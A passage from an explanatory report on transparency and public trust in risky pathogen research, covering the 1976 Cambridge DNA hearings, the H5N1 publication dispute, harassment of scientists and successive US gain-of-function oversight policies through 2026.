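Cambridge, just across the river, had dealt with a similar fear differently thirty years earlier. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried publicly that the resulting microbes might be dangerous. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss precautions, and NIH issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research.

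Harvard's openness had limits. *Current Opinion*, in Science for the People, a magazine run by activist scientists, records that an exposé in a local weekly paper helped prompt the city council's two hearings, on June 23 and July 7, 1976. Both drew overflow audiences. At the second, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that NIH classed as more dangerous, and agreed to set up a review board.

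City Manager James Sullivan had to choose the panel's members. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he decided against a mixture of supporters and opponents because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing about the hazards and he thought it would be very hard to find experts who had not already made up their minds. He appointed eight residents, including a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. They could hire consultants, inspect building plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

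The board worked like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. For example, the city required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and it required workers to take safety training, according to a National Library of Medicine summary.

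Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the best-known opponent, proposed a complete ban. It failed, and the council passed the board's rules (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Even Vellucci voted for them. By December 1977 a permanent citizens' committee was taking over the monitoring, with advice from members of the old board (Dahl, 1977). The pause had lasted seven months. Harvard lost little because its new laboratories were not due to open until May or June, but MIT, which had laboratories ready, lost more.

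The conclusions of eight people don't measure public opinion, and no one surveyed the rest of the city. Still, the outcome contrasts with the 2017 survey on DURC, in which most people who changed their answers after a short reading turned against the research. Unlike the survey respondents, the board spent a hundred hours on the subject, could question both sides and knew that it could attach conditions. People in Slovic's nuclear study gave the most credit to a local board with the power to close the plant, and the Cambridge board came closer to that than any other arrangement in these four cases.

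### Comparing the four

| Case | People harmed | Who made it public | Time before the public knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study | Hundreds of Black men, plus wives and children | A news agency reporter | 40 years | Study ended; fewer doctor visits for at least five years; disputed rise in deaths |
| Radiation experiments | Patients and others, many of them unaware | Congress, a newspaper, then a presidential committee | Decades | Records opened and rules changed; no measure of trust |
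| Boston laboratory | Three researchers | The university and health officials | Eight months after the first illnesses | New city rules; thirteen more years before level 4 work |
| Cambridge hearings | Nobody | Scientists, then a local paper | Known before most of the work began | Seven-month pause, then research under local rules |

The cases differ in too many ways to support a clear lesson. In Tuskegee the harm was terrible, the secret lasted for decades and an outsider exposed it, while in Cambridge nobody was hurt and scientists raised the danger themselves. Any of these differences could explain why Cambridge reached an agreement within a year. Having no accident to admit also helped. By contrast, an open hearing in Boston in November 2004 would have had to start by admitting that three researchers had been infected and that a public filing contained a false claim.

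Delay also does not measure mistrust. The Boston laboratory opened at level 4 after courts and regulators were satisfied, but some of its neighbors may trust it no more than they did in 2005. Similarly, the government opened the radiation records and adopted most of the recommendations, but this does not show what the families of the plutonium patients thought of the government afterward.

The Tuskegee syphilis study comes closest to showing how many years mistrust lasts, but it is an imperfect guide to virus research. The government deceived a particular group of people who had many other reasons to distrust white doctors, and the men most like the victims seem to have reacted most strongly. In the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, nobody has established that the research harmed anyone, so it is unclear whether it has victims or who would identify with them. If a laboratory caused a pandemic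 in the future, nearly everyone could identify with the victims.

Existing studies probably overstate how long mistrust usually lasts, because researchers rarely study exposures that people soon forgot. Economists study Tuskegee because it is notorious, and it is notorious partly because so many people reacted to it. The 1986 report on the radiation experiments would have been forgotten if a newspaper had not found the patients' names seven years later. The studies also leave out programs that are still secret, and nobody knows how many there are or how the public would react if they were exposed.

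## When is it right to withhold information about research?

The doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study had no defensible reason to withhold information from the men they studied, but publishing everything can also do harm. Someone who wants to spread a disease could use a published method, and an angry stranger could use a staff directory to find a scientist's house. People who withhold information about research usually cite security, privacy, the safety of scientists, or the need to discuss early doubts in private. Each reason can justify withholding some information, but rarely the facts a neighbor would most want, such as that a project exists, who funds it, who reviewed it, and why they approved it.

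### Two papers on bird flu

The case for withholding information is strongest when the concern is security, because nobody can undo publication. An editor can publish a withheld method later, but cannot take back one that thousands of people have read. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faced this choice when it reviewed the two H5N1 papers.

Eight members of the biosecurity board received the bird flu manuscripts on October 12, 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The full board debated them for more than five weeks. On November 21 it recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never asked for such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall,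 a microbiologist on the board, worried about setting a precedent, but decided that the work was too easy to repeat and that it would be wrong to "put a recipe out there".

The board had no legal authority over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but the journals agreed anyway. According to Holtcamp (2012) in *One Study, Two Paths*, *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked for them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both studies, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. They later extended the pause and ended it themselves after a year.

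The board's plan would have kept very little from the public. People would still have known that the experiments existed, that NIH had paid for them, and what they had found. Nobody needs the method to decide whether such research is acceptable. But other scientists needed it to check the work, and health officials in countries where the virus was circulating wanted it.

Nobody could work out how to release the results only to selected people. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws ruled out setting up such a system quickly. Selective release could also have damaged a 2011 WHO agreement on sharing flu viruses. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, the American plan sounded like a decision to keep the results from them. In practice, the board could choose only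 between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

NSABB met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. Members voted unanimously to publish one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the second. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term and might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them would do more harm to international cooperation. The minority thought the second paper would directly help someone misuse the work, and that health agencies were not equipped to benefit from it soon.

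Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp more bluntly that members "found out they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for it and no agency would take on the job. In its published findings, the board called for such a system but did not say that the lack of one had forced the choice. Someone who read only the findings would have concluded that the papers had turned out less dangerous than they first seemed, which was only part of the reason for the choice.

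The board's independence was also open to question. NIH had funded both studies, managed the board and paid for some of its members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favored publishing both papers, said of the worry about offending NIH, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," but added that he had followed his conscience. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, complained in a letter that the presentations at the March meeting were one-sided and designed to favor publication. NIH's director for the board disagreed.

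The dispute supports withholding a dangerous method in principle, but someone has to build the system for sharing it before the paper exists. Years before the dispute, in 2006, an NIH panel had called for research of this kind, and one of its members recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". In 2007 the board urged the government to have researchers report such risks at the start of a project, but the government largely ignored the advice. So officials could have told the public that the project existed and who was funding it, but not who had reviewed the danger of misuse or why they had accepted it, because nobody had reviewed it.

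Security also rarely justifies withholding information. Holtcamp describes a review of 734 project registrations at NIH. The first screening flagged 1.6%, about a dozen, as possible dual-use research of concern, but a closer look found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public. A laboratory that cites security to withhold its accident records or safety committee minutes should therefore have to explain what an attacker would gain from them.

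Some proposals go too far toward disclosure. *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, a 2025 commentary, recommends that researchers declare any dual-use potential at the outset and list the products of each phase in an open international repository. An early declaration would tell the public a good deal at little risk, but a detailed public list of altered viruses could reveal some of the information the board wanted to protect in 2011.

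### Patients and laboratory workers

Protecting the privacy of patients, research subjects and workers who fall ill seldom requires hiding what happened to them. Boston University could have announced in November 2004 that three researchers had caught tularemia, and explained how they were treated and what had changed in the laboratory, without naming anyone. Colleagues in a small laboratory might still guess who was ill, so there may be good reason to leave out dates and job titles too.

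Chinese officials cited personal privacy in 2021 when they said that some records of early COVID-19 patients could not leave the country. Privacy is a legitimate concern, but officials could have protected it in well-known ways, such as removing the names or letting outside experts read the records in Wuhan without copying them. Similarly, the Wuhan Institute of Virology could publish how many staff fell ill in late 2019 and their test results. That information would be weak evidence unless someone independent had seen the records behind it, because an institute hiding an infection would also be willing to publish a false count.

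### Threats against scientists

Scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 were often abused, and some were in danger. In a 2021 *Nature* survey of 321 of them, more than one in five had received threats of physical or sexual violence, 15% had received death threats and six had been physically attacked, according to an article in The Medical Republic by the reporter who worked on the survey.

It is harder to say how common this was, because people who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer a survey about it. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic*, from *Nature*'s publisher, warns that respondents had chosen to reply to an emailed invitation. For *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), Royan, Pendergrast and colleagues recruited 359 American doctors, scientists and trainees through Twitter.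 Of these, 64% reported harassment over their comments on COVID-19, and 18% said someone had published their private information.

The journal *Science* invited 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19 to take a survey, and 510 replied. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment* reports that 38% of respondents had experienced at least one type of attack, and that only a small minority had experienced intense harassment. If none of the researchers who didn't reply had been attacked, the true figure would be about 2%. It is surely higher, but the survey cannot show by how much. *Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated* (Mede, 2026), a review of international research, reports that 30 to 45% of academics have faced some form of public backlash, as have 50 to 80% of scientists who appear in the media.

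The abuse has also reduced what the public hears. The Medical Republic reports that many scientists who worked or commented on the origin of the virus stopped talking to journalists about it, and that organizations that arrange press briefings for scientists could not hold their usual ones on the subject.

This is a good reason to withhold home addresses, family details and the names of junior staff, but a weak reason to withhold the names of the institution, the funder and the approving committee, or the grounds for the committee's decision. Whether to name reviewers and senior advisers is harder to decide. Readers could discover the interests behind the *Lancet* statement only because its signers were named, but a reviewer whose name is public may get death threats. One compromise would be to publish each reviewer's field, type of employer and financial ties, and give the names to an inspector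 general who can check those details.

Secrecy might also make the hostility worse. In *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment*, Gligorić, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) reported two studies with a total of 749 participants. They found that people who saw scientists as incompetent and corrupt were more likely to approve of harassing them. If that belief leads to the approval, a laboratory that refuses to say who is responsible for its work without explaining why could increase the risk of harassment it wants to avoid.

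### Room to be wrong in private

Scientists need to be able to raise an alarming idea with colleagues and then drop it. The private messages behind the "Proximal Origin" paper show how bad a passing guess can look years later. If scientists expect strangers to read everything they write, they may discuss their doubts only by phone, leaving no record.

NSABB found a reasonable compromise in 2012. Its members argued in closed meetings and hundreds of emails, and the acting chair, Paul Keim, declined to reveal his vote. But the board published the tally and the minority's reasons, so anyone could see why a third of the voting members opposed publishing one paper, though not who those members were. Scientists writing a paper could do the same by stating which explanations they took seriously, what changed their minds and what still troubles them.

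The US Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice that came before a decision, for up to 25 years. But an agency has to claim the exemption openly, and the requester can challenge it in court. Morens avoided both checks by using a private account, and the exemption would not normally have covered messages to a grantee anyway.

### Does more disclosure bring more trust?

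In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubted that openness builds trust. She argued that institutions had become more open without the public becoming more trusting. She thought that a mass of unsorted information can leave people more confused, and that people who know their words will become public may write less honestly. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, because it is possible to keep a secret without deceiving anyone.

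The experiments described earlier fit part of this argument. A promise of open data hardly raised the credibility of the organizations in Landrum's study, and Slovic's respondents gave a nuclear plant little credit for not withholding information.

O'Neill's distinction helps in judging particular cases. If the journals had followed NSABB's first recommendation, readers would have known that the methods were missing. Boston University's silence left residents with a claim about its safety record that the university knew to be false, and the *Lancet* signers left readers thinking that the statement's organizer had no stake in the matter. Both left people believing something untrue, although they had mostly just said nothing. By this standard, a laboratory that has told its neighbors it has never had an accident must tell them when it has one.

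Critics of this view reply that people cannot place their trust well without evidence they can assess. Outsiders can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one if neither publishes anything. O'Neill largely agrees. She served on the working group for *Science as an Open Enterprise*, a 2012 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which called for scientific data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Disclosure is useful even if it doesn't raise trust, because it helps people recognize which laboratories to distrust. The remaining danger is that institutions will ignore this and use O'Neill's argument as an excuse not to disclose.

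For a virus laboratory, evidence that outsiders could assess would include inspection reports, a count of accidents, and the reasons for approving each risky project, along with any dissent. Most neighbors would never read these. But in Cambridge in 1976, eight residents spent a hundred hours reviewing similar evidence, and the rest of the city could rely on the judgment of people who weren't defending a laboratory.

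### Were virologists candid about the risk?

The 156 virologists whom Bahry answered in 2023 feared that congressional hearings would be used to discredit their field, that new laws would weaken defenses against emerging viruses, and that the public would trust science even less (Goodrum, Lowen et al., 2023, *Virology under the Microscope*). They accepted that some experiments are too risky to do, but said the rare ones that might make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic were already subject to "stringent oversight". They said scientists with the relevant expertise should set the policy, with Congress overseeing them.

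That same week, the HHS inspector general published the audit showing that the Wuhan research had never gone to the department's special outside review. Goodrum and colleagues presumably wrote their article before the audit came out. Still, they described how strict the review was for the experiments that reached it and said little about how officials chose them.

They also wrote that the benefits of the riskiest research often far outweigh its "theoretical risks", but did not estimate either. When the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch presented risk calculations at a 2015 workshop, the virologist Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 studies, replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense", according to The New Atlantis. It is fair to reject a bad estimate, but if nobody can sensibly estimate the risk, we can't be confident that the benefits are far larger.

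The sharpest disagreement was over the pandemic's origin. Goodrum and colleagues wrote that most virologists had been open-minded about it. Bahry thought this claim denied what everyone remembered from 2020, when prominent scientists dismissed a laboratory origin in leading journals. He also objected that they had cited the microbiologist David Relman in support of a natural origin, although Relman had written that no scenario could be confidently ruled in or out.

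Both could be right about virologists' attitudes, because most virologists could have been open-minded even if the best-known ones were not. Nobody seems to have surveyed them at the time. But the public heard from the best-known ones, and Goodrum and colleagues did not mention their early dismissals of a laboratory origin. Goodrum and colleagues also asked scientists and public figures to limit speculation that could feed conspiracy theories, which is in effect another argument for withholding information. The request came too late to do much good, since about two thirds of Americans already believed in a laboratory origin.

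Some of the signers had been more candid elsewhere. Casadevall and Imperiale, who both served on NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in August 2020 that opponents of such experiments had been right about how unprepared the world was for a pandemic. In December 2023 they and two colleagues published *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a report on a workshop of scientists with differing views.

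*Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, a 2024 commentary, argues that resisting regulation harms most microbiologists, because only a few laboratories do the risky work but the whole field shares the suspicion it causes. The commentary calls for people from outside the field to help make decisions, partly to protect public trust, though nobody has tested whether this would work. The New Atlantis complains that before the pandemic virologists never made a forceful case to the public for these experiments. They had argued about them for years in journals and at government meetings, and much of that debate was open to the public, but hardly anyone outside the field knew about it.

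## What can the public see of US oversight?

People who missed the virologists' debates could still judge this research by the government's reviews, if those reviews were public. Suppose a university virologist asks NIH for money to study whether a bird flu virus could start spreading between mammals, as the H5N1 teams did in the studies published in 2012. Since 2017 the government has written three sets of rules for such proposals.

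| | 2017 framework | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Began in December 2017 | Due to begin in May 2025, but never did | Issued in July 2026, still incomplete in early December |
| Who flags the proposal | NIH staff | The researcher, a university committee and NIH | The researcher, a university committee and NIH |
| Who reviews it | An HHS panel | A department-level panel | One body for the whole government, if the project is borderline |
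| Who decides on funding | NIH | NIH | NIH, unless the work is banned |
| What the public sees | Neither the panel's members nor its reviews | No detailed account of the projects | A yearly report and probably the members' names |

### A pause, then a panel

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A committee of NIH scientists decided which NIH grants the pause covered. In mid-2016 its members privately discussed whether EcoHealth's proposed work in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through without deeper checks, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The group is a persistent critic of this research, so its account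 is unlikely to favor NIH, but it draws on the government's own emails, without which outsiders would know little about the discussion.

The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. It covered experiments that officials could reasonably expect to create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

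Under P3CO, NIH's scientific reviewers would first have rated the bird flu proposal on its merits. If it scored well, staff at NIAID, the institute that wanted to pay for it, would have decided whether it met the definition. If they thought it did, they would have sent it to an HHS panel, which weighed the dangers against the benefits and advised on funding. Otherwise, nobody outside NIH needed to look at it. The inspector general's audit found that the Wuhan experiments were not sent to the panel for this reason.

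HHS published neither the panel's reviews nor its members' names. In 2018 the panel cleared two H5N1 projects from the laboratories whose work had started the earlier dispute. The public found out only when the journal *Science* reported it in February 2019. HHS told the journal that it could not release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of a grant competition.

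In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2025) reports that the panel only ever reviewed a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed without changes. The low number could mean that hardly anyone proposed dangerous experiments, or that NIH staff rarely referred them. To tell which, the public would need a list of the projects that staff considered but did not refer, with the reasons, and NIH did not publish one.

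The framework did not cover experiments without federal money. In October 2022, Boston University scientists drew criticism for an experiment that combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. University officials replied that the rules did not apply because the study was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

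The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, was one of two official bodies that criticized P3CO in January 2023. It reported that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so staff at different agencies could apply the phrase differently. It urged HHS to tell researchers, Congress and the public more about the panel, including its members' expertise.

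NSABB, the government's biosecurity board, wanted the rules to cover more viruses. Its members began discussing changes in January 2020 but stopped to work on the pandemic, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times. COVID-19 strengthened the case for change because it killed millions of people but only a small fraction of those it infected, and officials applying P3CO might not have counted a virus like that as highly virulent. The board also wanted to end blanket exemptions for vaccine development and for monitoring natural viruses. It was less specific about the benefits of enhancing dangerous pathogens. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reports that the board described these benefits in terms of what might become possible.

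### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House released a policy that merged the rules for dual use research of concern (DURC) with those for enhanced pathogens. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the list of organisms and experiments needing review and puts heavy new burdens on universities. The policy was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reprints an article from *Science*.

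The bird flu proposal would have fallen into the stricter of the policy's two categories. Under the procedure NIH planned to use, the virologist would have had to raise the issue herself and work out the category with a review committee at her university, which would have sent its assessment to NIH. A department-level panel would then have reviewed the proposal.

This would have meant that someone outside NIH looked at every proposal the researcher flagged. But the committee would have belonged to the university, which would also want the grant. Britschgi points out that NIH and other funding agencies would still have decided which experiments went up to the department. For NIH grants that department is HHS, which includes NIH, so no one independent of both the funder and the applicant would have had to look at the proposal.

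Scientists on both sides of the debate mostly liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had presented risk calculations to virologists in 2015, gave it an A minus. But he was disappointed that the government would not publish detailed information about the research it evaluated, telling them, "The transparency is far from transparent." Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has warned against impeding useful virus research, also welcomed the policy but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

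The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### Eleven months late

The order also required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and to suspend such work in the United States until the new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research. In June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explained how the agency would terminate or suspend existing projects, and in July NIH suspended 40 of them.

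Few people liked the list. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Almost none were about viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects. He may be right, or staff may have read the order's definition more narrowly than he did. Outsiders cannot tell which without the staff's reasons for each project.

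The government missed its September 2, 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go that August. He saw no practical reason for the delay, and told Britschgi that the arguments he witnessed were about "how much does the public get to see" and whether government bodies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Nickels had lost those arguments and his job, so his account is one-sided, but it suggests that officials were negotiating over public access in private.

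The White House science office approved the policy on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28, almost eleven months late. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, presented it as fulfilling a promise of "strong and transparent oversight" he made at his confirmation hearing (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

### The proposal under the 2026 policy

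The virologist's proposal would now fail before it reached NIH. She wants to know whether a bird flu virus can become able to spread between mammals, so her work seeks easier transmission and a change in the species infected, which are two of the policy's seven outcomes. A pandemic would also clearly be a significant negative consequence, so if she describes the project truthfully, no federal agency may fund it.

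She could revise it to study how the immune system recognizes the virus. Making the virus spread more easily would no longer be an aim, though it might happen by accident. Under the policy, this is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after an extra review. She has to state her classification in writing, and an official at her university certifies the application under penalty of law. She then prepares an initial analysis of the risks and benefits with a university committee of at least five people who know the science and have no conflict of interest. If NIH is considering the grant, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for preventing the dangerous outcome.

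NIH sends these documents to a new "independent third-party review body" that serves every federal agency. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, and NIH then decides. If the experiment later turns out to fit the banned definition, the virologist must stop at once and notify NIH within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. In a law firm's advice to clients, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026) warns that a false statement could also expose an institution to claims under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

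Oversight starts with the researcher declaring that her work might be dangerous. If she declares that it isn't, and neither her university nor NIH notices a mistake, the review body may never consider the project. The review body's main defense is random auditing, in which it may check up to 25% of such negative declarations each year.

Even at the maximum audit rate, a false declaration has a 75% chance of escaping detection if auditors recognize every one they check. Someone who made three would have a 42% chance of escaping every time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A one-in-four chance of a penalty as heavy as a five-year ban would probably deter most people from lying. It would do less to prevent false declarations by researchers who sincerely misjudge their own work.

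Auditing the maximum, a quarter of negative declarations, may also be unrealistic. If researchers filed 10,000 in a year (an invented figure), the body responsible would have to audit about ten every working day and also review borderline proposals. Because the policy's wording is "may" and "up to", auditing none would comply with it.

### How independent is the review body?

The review body is more independent of NIH than the old HHS panel was. It is supposed to include both officials and outside experts, in fields ranging from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. NIH can't handle a borderline proposal entirely in-house.

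The agencies that fund the research also set up the new body, and under the policy it can only make recommendations. The Executive Office of the President has the final say over each agency's plan for carrying out the policy. In the trade magazine article *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), one expert wondered what gap the body would fill and who would choose its members.

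The *Risky Research Review Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Rand Paul, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review proposed federal funding for high-risk work. Because the board would be established by law, abolishing it would take another law. A later administration could rewrite the 2026 policy or abolish its review body without asking Congress, just as the 2025 order set aside the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect. Members of either body would be part of the executive branch, and the president's party could still influence who served.

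The policy does not let agencies skip the review for national security reasons, a possibility Nickels had feared. They can request a faster review of at most 30 days if the research is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency. To do so, they must judge that the benefits exceed the risks, which is much of what the reviewers are supposed to decide.

### What a neighbor would learn

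When Trump signed the executive order, Bhattacharya told reporters that "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" In one sense, an elected government has now said no to the most dangerous category of research on the public's behalf. But nobody has to ask the public about borderline projects like the virologist's revised proposal, or tell them in advance.

The review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which is more than HHS did under P3CO. It may leave out anything that could compromise national security, laboratory security, business secrets or personal information. The policy does not require the report to name laboratories or explain decisions, so a reader could learn how many projects the body approved without learning whether any were nearby. The body must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't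 specify who receives this information, but the US government describes the body as "public-facing", which suggests that officials intend to publish the names.

Other useful information stays inside the government. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, explains that agencies will send the White House yearly reports on the reviewed projects. The policy does not require agencies to publish these reports, the number of audits, or the number of false declarations found. The last two figures would be the best evidence of whether researchers classify their own work honestly.

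Privately funded research is even harder to see. A university that receives federal life-science money must now look for potentially dangerous work that others fund and report it to its main federal funder each year, so an agency would at least learn of a study like Boston University's in 2022. But agencies will treat the reports as business secrets where appropriate. The policy encourages but does not require organizations that receive no federal money to adopt similar procedures.

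Neighbors may have no seat on the university committee either, because the US government encourages universities to include members of the local community but does not require it. For example, a January 2026 charter at the University of North Texas Health Science Center, written before the new policy, assigns the riskiest work, dual-use and gain-of-function research, to a subset of the biosafety committee. Local residents sit on the full committee, which reviews ordinary laboratory work, but are left out of the subset (UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026)).

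### What counts as dangerous?

Scientists' most common complaint about the policy is that they can't tell what it bans. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for tighter rules, fears officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, thought the new one was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

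The line between banned and borderline work is hard to draw. An experiment is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes with serious consequences, and borderline if it "could potentially" do so, which roughly means that experts see a non-trivial chance. The policy does not define a substantial risk. Suppose specialists put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 5%. One university might call that substantial and cancel the project, while another might call it only potential and send the project for review. A third might think the chance was much lower and decide there was no problem, in which case the review body would see the project only if someone at NIH noticed it or an auditor happened to pick it.

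The policy is also unclear about benefits. Its opening says that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says the potential benefit of developing medical treatments should be weighed against the potential harm. The ban is a balancing test if a likely vaccine can take an experiment out of the banned category, and the footnote has no purpose if it can't. The policy is no clearer about borderline work. One section allows it after review and requires a plan for reducing its risks, while the definitions state that such a plan is not meant to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". A researcher who read only the definitions might conclude that borderline work was banned too.

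Vague rules with severe penalties tend to push cautious people away from work that would probably be allowed. The virologist could lose her funding for failing to recognize a dangerous outcome she had not expected, so she might study something else. The American Society for Microbiology expects this to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research. The society represents the people whose grants are at stake, but Lipsitch, who does not share that interest, also worries about the wording.

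Some of the vagueness comes from dropping the old list of organisms, under which a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism could escape review. A published set of worked examples would make universities' judgments more consistent, and federal agencies were supposed to provide such guidance by November.

### What was in place by December 2026

The review body was due by October 18 and the agencies' guidance by November 17. A version of Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, that included an entry dated November 16 still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes, with advice to keep monitoring agency guidance. No agency seems to have announced either the review body or NIH's guidance by early December.

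Agencies might argue that their guidance is not yet late, because the policy gives them 120 days in one section and 180 days in another, and the longer period ends on January 16, 2027. Universities that receive federal life-science money must set up their review committees by the same date, so they may have to design the committees before they know what standards the committees will apply.

The delay most affects researchers whose work is already on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. The 40 projects suspended in July 2025 have therefore been waiting about 17 months for a decision on whether they are dangerous. The public has no decisions to examine either, and the review body's first yearly report is presumably at least a year away.

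### Accident reports and committee minutes

A separate draft policy from NIH would show the public far more of what happens in ordinary laboratories. Biosafety committees, which review genetic engineering experiments at each institution, originated in the NIH guidelines that Cambridge argued about in 1976. Since June 2025, NIH has posted the membership of every active committee, and it expects institutions to publish the minutes of their meetings.

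NIH released the draft on August 19, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The draft would extend the committees' oversight beyond genetic engineering to work with natural pathogens and toxins, and to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the study (NIH). NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November, and any final version would take effect six months after publication.

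The biggest change concerns accidents. At present, people can request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but they have to know there is something to request. Under the draft, institutions would have to post every report on a public website, including reports of minor incidents that they need not send to NIH, according to a comparison table published by NIH (2026). Any confirmed or suspected laboratory infection would count as an incident, so the tularemia cases at Boston University in 2004 would have produced a public report, even though the bacteria were natural. How much that report would have helped the neighbors depends on how soon it appeared, since they were in the middle of hearings on the new laboratory.

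Posting everything can create the problem of unsorted information that O'Neill warned about. A laboratory that records every mouse bite may look more dangerous than one that records few, and a serious exposure could be hard to find among the bites. NIH would require standard templates for incident reports and minutes, which should make institutions easier to compare. But institutions would keep their committee rosters on their own websites instead of sending them to NIH each year, so a reader might have to search hundreds of sites for what is now in one place. The draft would also let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, and those would presumably get less discussion in the minutes.

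Under the draft and the July policy, a resident could read the minutes of the committee that oversees routine experiments at the local university. The committee that weighs potentially dangerous gain-of-function research would have to keep records for federal inspectors, but the July policy does not require it to publish minutes.

### How Canada does it

Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee in July 2024 that US oversight of pathogen research is arguably the most rigorous in the world and that many other governments draw on it (Wolinetz (2024)). The White House had released the second set of rules two months earlier. She was probably thinking of how closely officials examine individual proposals.

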